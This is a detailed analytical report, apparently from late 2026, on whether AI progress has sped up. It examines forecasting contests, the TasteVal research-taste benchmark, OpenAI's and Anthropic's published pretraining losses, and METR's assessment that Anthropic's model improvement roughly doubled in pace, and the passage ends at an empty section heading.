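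AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own employees' work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks that employees assigned them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

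A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work at OpenAI would be about 20 months behind the extrapolation. If that delay stayed constant, horizons on real work would grow at the same pace as the extrapolated ones, and any speed-up on benchmarks would reach real work 20 months later. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one from June to October 2026.

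This is some of the best evidence for a narrow gain, because it concerns real work and includes a trend. But four months is a short time, and employees may assign harder or vaguer tasks as they come to trust the models, which would lower the measured horizon. Naam's comparison also depends on extending the relationship between ECI scores and time horizons into a range where METR has few tasks. The comparison starts in June 2026, so it cannot show how the pace of real work changed in 2024 or at the beginning of 2026.

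### Forecasting

Some of the fastest improvement outside the standard benchmarks has been in predicting events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, which are AI models with software for researching questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

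| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to about a quarter of a point in just over a year. The summer result is a statistical tie, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The tie applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

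The bots made no visible gain on the professionals over the first four seasons, and the gap was wider at the end than at the start. Nearly all the catching up happened between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but there was no comparison in between to show when. Each season also has new questions, so some of the change in the gap comes from questions that happened to suit one side. Even so, the fall from 20 points to 1 is large compared with the earlier changes.

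In other results, too, bots now forecast nearly as well as skilled people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with a company that builds such agents, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

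It is less clear that the bots have acquired human-like judgment. De Neufville still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but now believes that judgment matters less in forecasting than it seemed to. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week, and one agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If this explanation is right, the bots caught up partly by replacing judgment with research, and we can infer little from their success about work where research would not settle the answer.

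Forecasting is also easier to score than it first appears, because each question has a definite answer after weeks or months. A developer can take thousands of past questions that were settled after a model's training data ended, ask the model to predict the answers, and reward accurate probabilities. Forecasting therefore tests whether progress extends to skills that get less attention from benchmark makers, but not whether it extends to work that nobody can score.

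### Choosing experiments

The same is true of experimental research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code, so a model's own programming skill does not affect its score.

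Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that reaches that expert's score with half as much experimental computation has an efficiency of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an efficiency of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

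The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and about every three months after that (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Over the nine months to September 2026, efficiency would grow 8-fold at the new pace, compared with 1.6-fold at the old one. This efficiency measure is one of the few measures of research judgment with enough dates to show a change of pace.

However, the speed-up depends on how Jaffe and Sherburn measure progress. When they used the models' final scores instead of their efficiency, they found no break in the trend, with performance doubling every 14.6 months.

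Both results can be true if each doubling of computation adds a fixed amount to the score. Suppose each doubling adds 5 points, and the best final score rises from 10 to 20 in one period of 14.6 months and from 20 to 40 in the next. The first rise equals the gain from two doublings of computation, and the second equals the gain from four. Efficiency then doubles every 7.3 months in the first period and every 3.7 months in the second, although the final score grows at the same exponential rate in both.

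The reported change, from 14 months to three, is larger than the one in this example, so the conversion may not explain all of it. Efficiency is the more useful figure for estimating how much computation AI can save in research. Anyone asking whether models' research taste began to improve faster has to explain why the final scores show no such change.

The tasks are private, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But AI developers want to automate their own research, and they can train models on the numerical results of experiments. Rapid gains on these tasks could therefore come from general progress or from training on similar research problems.

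Forecasting and TasteVal offer little support for a general speed-up in 2024. Forecasting bots did not visibly close the gap with professional forecasters between late 2024 and mid-2025, and TasteVal's efficiency followed the slower trend until December 2025. Both then improved rapidly at some point between mid-2025 and September 2026. This pattern fits a narrow speed-up in 2024 and a broader one later, but the evidence is limited. The Metaculus comparison has no data from before the 2024 bend, and fitting a single break to TasteVal could hide a smaller, earlier one.

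| Task | Ease of checking | Trend available | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI evaluations | Hard; experts grade each design | Two dates, a year apart | Improving, from "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Hard; depends on human ratings | None reported | Unknown; below people in 2026 |
| Choosing between research proposals | Hard; experts often disagree | None | Unknown; below people in 2026 |
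| Anticipating research ideas | Moderate; later papers provide a reference | None | Unknown; below research communities in 2026 |
| Helping experienced developers | Moderate; time is measurable, but selection distorts it | Two trials | Improving, from a slowdown to a probable speed-up |
| Writing code that maintainers accept | Moderate; a person reviews each change | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | Improving, perhaps more slowly than test scores |
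| Completing freelance projects | Hard; people assess each result | Possible, because later agents can repeat the projects | Near zero at launch in 2025 |
| Doing tasks for OpenAI's employees | Varies with the task | June to October 2026 | Improving, more slowly than benchmark extrapolations |
| Forecasting events | Easy once the event has happened | Six seasons from 2024 to 2026, with a gap | No visible gain on professionals until mid-2025, then close to parity |
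| Choosing experiments | Easy once the experiments have run | 2023 to 2026 | Faster since December 2025 by efficiency; no change of pace by final score |

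## Checking a measure taken before reinforcement learning

Forecasting contests, developer trials and benchmarks all test finished models, after reinforcement learning. Developers measure pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text, before that stage, so reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. If targeted reinforcement learning caused a speed-up, the capability index should start rising faster without a change in the trend of pretraining loss.

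### How to calculate the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next word, and does the same for the other words. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Real models predict tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words.

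Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 5%. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, 2.00, is the loss. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 7.4. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely words. A better model that gave "chocolate" 10% would have a loss of 1.77 and a perplexity of 5.9. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

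The model doesn't solve problems in this test, so practice on benchmark questions helps little. OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before answering, doesn't reduce perplexity either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

### Thirteen models and one bend

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of successive models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). The paper uses them to support a proposal for pacing AI development. Developers would agree on limits on the loss and would not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

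The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase. Unpublished code makes a good test because it is unlikely to be in the training data collected from the web. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, warns that if the test text is too similar to the training data, a change that only helps a model memorise will seem to make it smarter. The staff considered their codebase the best text they had for avoiding this problem.

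GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (2.5), and the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76 (2.1). Code is much easier to predict than a sentence about chocolate, because so much of it follows fixed patterns.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and just under one year at the later pace.

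The ratio is less certain than the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. The ratio is uncertain partly because the earlier slope is close to zero. An earlier slope of 0.032 a year instead of 0.022 would make the ratio 4.9, and a slope of 0.012 would make it 13.

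### Almost no change in 2024

The loss was nearly flat when the ECI began rising faster. It fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI on 4 December with loss figures for Anthropic's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is a good research tool, and that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal while hardly changing the loss. Kaplan compares losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary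 of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, but their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The near-identical losses also fit Kourabi and Patel's account, in which OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o. The flat stretch in the loss therefore partly reflects OpenAI's reuse of one pretrained model, not just a series of failed attempts to improve pretraining.

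Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. (Claude 3.6 is the common name for the updated 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.) The three releases span eight months, so scores rose by about 15 points a year with little contribution from pretraining.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, is a useful exception. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o but 12 points lower than o3, even though o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5. Better pretraining raised capability, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised it more.

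These comparisons place the source of the 2024 speed-up after pretraining. They can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the extra computation per answer, which Epoch AI dates to the same few months. They also can't show whether the gain was narrow, because reinforcement learning that improved every skill would leave the pretraining loss unchanged too. They don't rule out Lewis's measurement artefact either, since a skewed choice of benchmarks would not affect the loss.

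### How much improvement happens at a fixed loss

GPT-4o and o3 are only two models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version and fitted a formula of this kind:

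ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

Here c is the number of points the ECI rises each year among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half that pace came from something other than a lower loss. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

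The 6.9 points include everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, such as better reinforcement learning and more practice on tasks like those in benchmarks. They are therefore a rough upper limit on how much targeting after pretraining added to these models' scores. The limit doesn't cover targeting during pretraining, because adding more code to the training data may also lower the loss.

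Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to leading closed models. The share seems to vary a lot, since nearly all of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came at a fixed loss.

### The bend of 2026

Reinforcement learning cannot directly explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026. It could contribute indirectly if developers use reasoning models to write or select the next model's pretraining text, or to find better pretraining methods. But in either case, the next model would have improved at predicting text before it practiced on any checkable tasks.

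It is less clear that overall progress also sped up. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI was 10 points higher. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would raise the AECI by more than 50 points a year. But the record ECI score rose by only 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The conversion is crude because it is based on two models, but the mismatch is large enough to take seriously.

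Three METR researchers tried to explain the mismatch in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They see no break in early 2026 in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. They suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use a long output. A model that gains more from writing thousands of tokens of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks even if its loss stays the same, and both indices let models write at length.

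Suppose the index rose by 15 points in 2025, with 1 point from better pretraining and 14 from better use of long outputs. In 2026 it might rise by 15 more, with 8 from pretraining and 7 from long outputs. The loss would fall much faster in the second year, but the index would rise at the same pace. If something like this happened, progress in 2026 was no faster than before but depended less on the kind of training that most directly targets benchmarks. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation in a METR note, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports.

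OpenAI may also have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the bend. A model code-named Spud appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

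The loss figures are compatible with this. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a loss of 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the earlier fitted pace but far less than seven times. OpenAI's loss had also fallen fairly quickly before, by 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about half the pace of 2026. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once it has used up its backlog. The losses of its next few models will help test this.

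Anthropic's curve provides some further support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds this less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If OpenAI was catching up after a pause, we would expect its curve to bend more than Anthropic's. Anthropic had no such pause, so its smaller bend would need another cause.

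The two companies' histories also differ on the public index. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, argued after METR's study of Anthropic that the industry's 2024 speed-up was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's later change could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning.

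Loss can help test whether reinforcement learning caused all of Anthropic's speed-up. If it did, the company's loss should have stayed on its earlier trend, as OpenAI's did in 2024. Anthropic's loss bent modestly from that trend, which suggests that pretraining contributed something but doesn't show how much. A late start on reinforcement learning could still account for most of the speed-up.

### Can targeted data lower the loss?

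Pretraining also involves some targeting, because developers choose the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much that choice matters. They combined published training methods from every year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from every year, trained a small model on each combination, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These models were tiny compared with commercial ones, so the relative contributions may differ for OpenAI's models.

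OpenAI's test text is all code, and coding is one of the skills that developers target most. If a developer raises the share of code in its training data from 20% to 40%, the model's loss on unseen code falls. Its loss on novels or legal documents may stay the same or even rise, but OpenAI's test would show only the improvement on code. In that case, the bend of 2026 could be a narrow acceleration that began in pretraining.

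The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection on social media and worried that the shape of the graph might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but adds that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. Models can still be compared on a small sample, because they all predict the same text and an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss. A bigger problem would be if the sample happens to contain a lot of one kind of code that recent models have been trained on.

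Ivanov's study partly answers the objection about code. It measured loss on three collections of text (code, web pages and other material), all published after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one collection well also tended to predict the others well, and the main result was almost the same whichever collection was used.

This is reassuring about open-weight models but is weaker evidence about OpenAI. A trillion-parameter model predicts nearly everything better than an 8-billion-parameter one, so losses on code and web pages would be closely related across Ivanov's models even if some developers had favoured code. The objection is about a change over time at one company. OpenAI could settle much of the objection by publishing the same 13 models' losses on recent text that contains no code.

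### What the units can hide

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 900. If the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the new one cuts it into 970 longer tokens, the loss per token is 0.93, even though the model predicts the passage equally well.

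If OpenAI made no correction and the new tokenizer uses 3% fewer tokens for code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.877 on GPT-4's scale. Pretraining would then have improved about as much before the 2024 speed-up as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 would be unaffected, because models built on the same pretrained model use the same tokenizer. That comparison is therefore the safer evidence that the gains of 2024 came after pretraining.

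The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because parts of any text are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. If the minimum is 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss, and if it is 0.30, the fall removed a quarter. Such a minimum would not explain the bend, because the same fall removes a larger share of the avoidable loss when the loss is already low. Measured this way, progress in 2026 would be more than seven times as fast as before.

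According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties, including the unknown floor and the lack of a direct link between loss and tests of what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A bend in the loss therefore shows that models began improving faster at predicting text, but not how much faster any particular skill improved.

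Comparing companies is harder still, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code. Anthropic could have a higher loss just because its code is less repetitive. oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable, and even these depend on how predictable each company's code is. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

Developers can also manipulate the loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. A company could use a subtler version of this trick to stay within a limit based on loss. Companies didn't have this reason to manipulate the loss before anyone proposed limits, so such tricks are unlikely to have affected the figures for 2022 to 2026.

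If companies adopt limits, later figures will be harder to trust. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch crude tricks, but it may be unclear whether changing a tokenizer or training a model to predict several tokens at once counts as one. oaoage adds Kaplan's concern that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Capability could then keep rising while the loss stayed flat, as happened at OpenAI in 2024.

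## Judging a developer's own index: Anthropic in 2026

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's loss figures largely on trust, because the company measures them on its own private code. They have the same problem with its capability index, the AECI. How much of the AECI they can check matters because it is the main public evidence that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled.

### The AECI and the slope ratio

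The AECI applies Epoch AI's approach to a different set of tests, which includes public benchmarks and many of Anthropic's internal ones. Both scales give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, but their scores are not interchangeable because the tests differ. An index rises faster when more of its tests measure the skills that are improving fastest.

Questions in internal tests are unlikely to leak onto the web. But Anthropic's staff can still train models on similar tasks or use the scores to choose between versions of a model.

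Anthropic measures a change of pace with a *slope ratio*, the slope of the AECI after a breakpoint divided by the slope before it. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic reports the ratio in its system cards, which describe a new model's test results and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, gave two versions. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

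The second ratio is so high because the later slope depends on only two models. On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic announced them 61 days apart, so the slope is 48 points a year. Moving one model's date to shorten that gap by 18 days would raise the slope to 68 points a year and the ratio by about 40%. The right date is debatable, since employees often use a model well before its announcement.

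Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. It scored about 1 point above the trend through Opus 4.6, which Anthropic considered within the normal error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the same trend. Opus 4.7 did not set a record, so the ratio did not change. Mowshowitz gives two later figures: a speed-up of 1.5 or more from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, though this may not be an AECI slope ratio, and a ratio of about 1.7 from a card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models.

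Anthropic's explanation changed during the year. In April it credited its human researchers and gave no details. In August it stated publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97.

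These August figures describe how much AI speeds up research. The slope ratio describes how fast the models improve, whatever the cause, so the two can differ even when both are correct.

Anthropic had also become less sure of its tests. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that by early November Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

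### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The 8-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview took two months, whereas at the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year it would have taken about six. But outside estimates put Mythos Preview close to the existing trend on the public ECI, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Ramez Naam also converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale, with help from a Claude model, and got a less impressive result than Anthropic's. Such conversions are rough, and in Naam's graph the score for Claude 3 Opus did not match the public figure, although most others did.

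Both results could be correct. The public trend follows the best model from any developer, while Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own models. If a company is 6 points behind the leaders and catches up in one release, the new model will be 6 points above the company's trend and on the industry's. The difference in tests could also explain the gap. If the AECI includes more agentic coding (editing and running code over many steps) than the ECI, and Mythos Preview was especially good at it, its AECI score would rise more than its ECI score. Outsiders cannot check this because they do not have the internal tests or their scores.

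Another possible reason is that Mythos was a larger model. It was a new tier above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest, and a company benefits from adding a bigger tier only once. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, supports this explanation, because one would expect it to show more of the gain if better training methods had caused all of it. The comparison is weaker if Anthropic settled on the methods for Opus 4.7 much earlier, or used less computing power on it than its earlier trend implied.

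Chance was also a reasonable explanation in April, when the case for a speed-up depended heavily on one score. It became less convincing as later models also scored well above the old trend. By October, METR's graph showed the best models gaining about 29 points a year.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not test Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

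Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this judgment on everything they had seen, including evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read the evidence with that conclusion in mind.

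The AECI provided the measured part of the estimate. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR's result also depended on its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed. Other assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

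That assumption matters because few models have informative scores on both the easiest and the hardest tests. If the fit places the hardest tests further up the scale, the newest models move up with them and recent progress looks faster. At a ratio of 1.1, an earlier pace of 15 points a year would have risen only to 16.5, a change that would be very hard to detect with so few models. The AECI alone therefore cannot establish that Anthropic's pace doubled.

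The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, is also a problem because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of it, which makes the later pace look faster. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires twice the *fastest* sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. But if the fastest sustained pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 29 would be 1.6 times as fast, and the AECI would not meet the first condition.

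When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. For example, the best score from any developer might have risen by 20 points a year before October 2025 and by 28 afterwards, while Anthropic's own best score rose by 15 a year and then by 28.5. Anthropic would then have improved more slowly than the industry before October 2025 and at about the same pace afterwards. This fits METR researchers' finding that the public ECI shows no break in early 2026.

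METR gives two possible explanations for the lower ratio. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the company's acceleration. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. In that case, benchmark training would have inflated the other developers' earlier scores, and 1.4 would understate the acceleration.

Under either reading, Anthropic could still have increased its benchmark-directed training in late 2025. A company that used to do little of this training has more room to increase it, and if Anthropic did, some of its extra 14 points a year would come from targeting benchmarks. METR's conclusion is limited to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to target. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also thinks it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

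### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose when Anthropic did so. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

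Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

METR published the AECI graph, so readers can see the rise in scores and fit other lines to it. But because of the redactions, they cannot check METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI.

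### The estimate that AI caused 80% of it

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, a figure based on judgment rather than a formula. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main cause.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take the estimate to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This follows if the causes' effects multiply, because 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. The remaining causes would then account for a factor of about 1.15.

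Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. According to Brinsa, one described testing many more ideas with AI's help, including kinds of experiments that had once seemed too slow to set up. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third employee's "favored interpretation" was a non-AI factor, but readers cannot evaluate it because Anthropic redacted everything else about it.

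Informal polls of employees seem to offer only a weak check on the estimate. Around the time of Mythos Preview, technical staff estimated that AI made them about 4 times as productive. In October they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the October polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was already sceptical of the lower figure. Taken literally, that figure means that AI is as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking.

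Even if the polls were accurate, the result would depend on how a gain for researchers translates into faster overall progress. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about a 40-fold gain. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold gain would be enough to make progress 1.75 times as fast. If each estimate represents a power law, a 12-fold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's conversion and 2.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's. Cotra estimates that sustaining a doubled pace would now take roughly a tenfold gain, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with quite different ones.

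METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but researchers also need compute to test ideas before a training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers much faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand this research compute in proportion. Counting that expansion separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

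Tadepalli uses a formula by Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives 44% for the extra labour that AI provides. Tadepalli does not think the conclusion depends on this particular formula.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had given its staff more experiments to run, AI also indirectly caused the purchase. The distinction matters for what happens next because Anthropic can buy only so much hardware, however useful its models become.

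### Refitting the trend with other models

METR's graph includes unreleased models under names such as Model 2 and Model 4. Outsiders can therefore refit the trend with different models, but they cannot change the benchmarks. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the graph in several ways.

Mowshowitz considers it valid to read the data on released models as showing a one-off jump with Mythos and no other change in pace, but not once unreleased models are included. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

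However, even if a jump alone is ruled out, there could still have been a jump followed by faster progress. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. The ratio is 1.69 if the slope doesn't change until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, which gives researchers some time to make use of it.

The table compares these accounts, using an earlier pace of 15 points a year. It assumes a jump of 5.8 points in April 2026, which is how far Mythos Preview was above the old trend.

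| What changed | Rise from October 2025 to October 2026 | Rise from October 2025 to October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 30 |
| A jump only | 20.8 | 35.8 |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the pace | 25.5 | 50 |
| No jump, 1.9 times the pace from the start | 28.5 | 57 |

After one year, the last two accounts differ by only 3 points, so errors in a few scores could make either look better. The difference grows to 7 points after two years. A jump with no later change of pace is already about 8 points below METR's trend, which is why the unreleased models are such strong evidence against that account.

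The result also changes when only one family of models is used. dprkay's line for recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, against 27 to 29 for Mythos models. The two slopes cannot both last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. Opus 4.7 was about 5 points behind Mythos Preview, and at those rates Opus models would close a gap of that size in less than a year. dprkay suggests that Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now train it on the outputs of the larger Mythos models, but considers this only a partial explanation. If Opus is catching up this way, its steep line overstates how fast Anthropic's best models are improving.

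dprkay's own view is that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, but that for much of 2026 the figure was closer to 1.5. These are informal refits by one person, without error estimates, and dprkay also takes seriously the possibility that the apparent bend is noise. Still, they agree with METR's analysis that the pace increased. They disagree about how much of the gain was a one-off, and with so few models the scores cannot settle that yet.

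### Checks that need the individual benchmark scores

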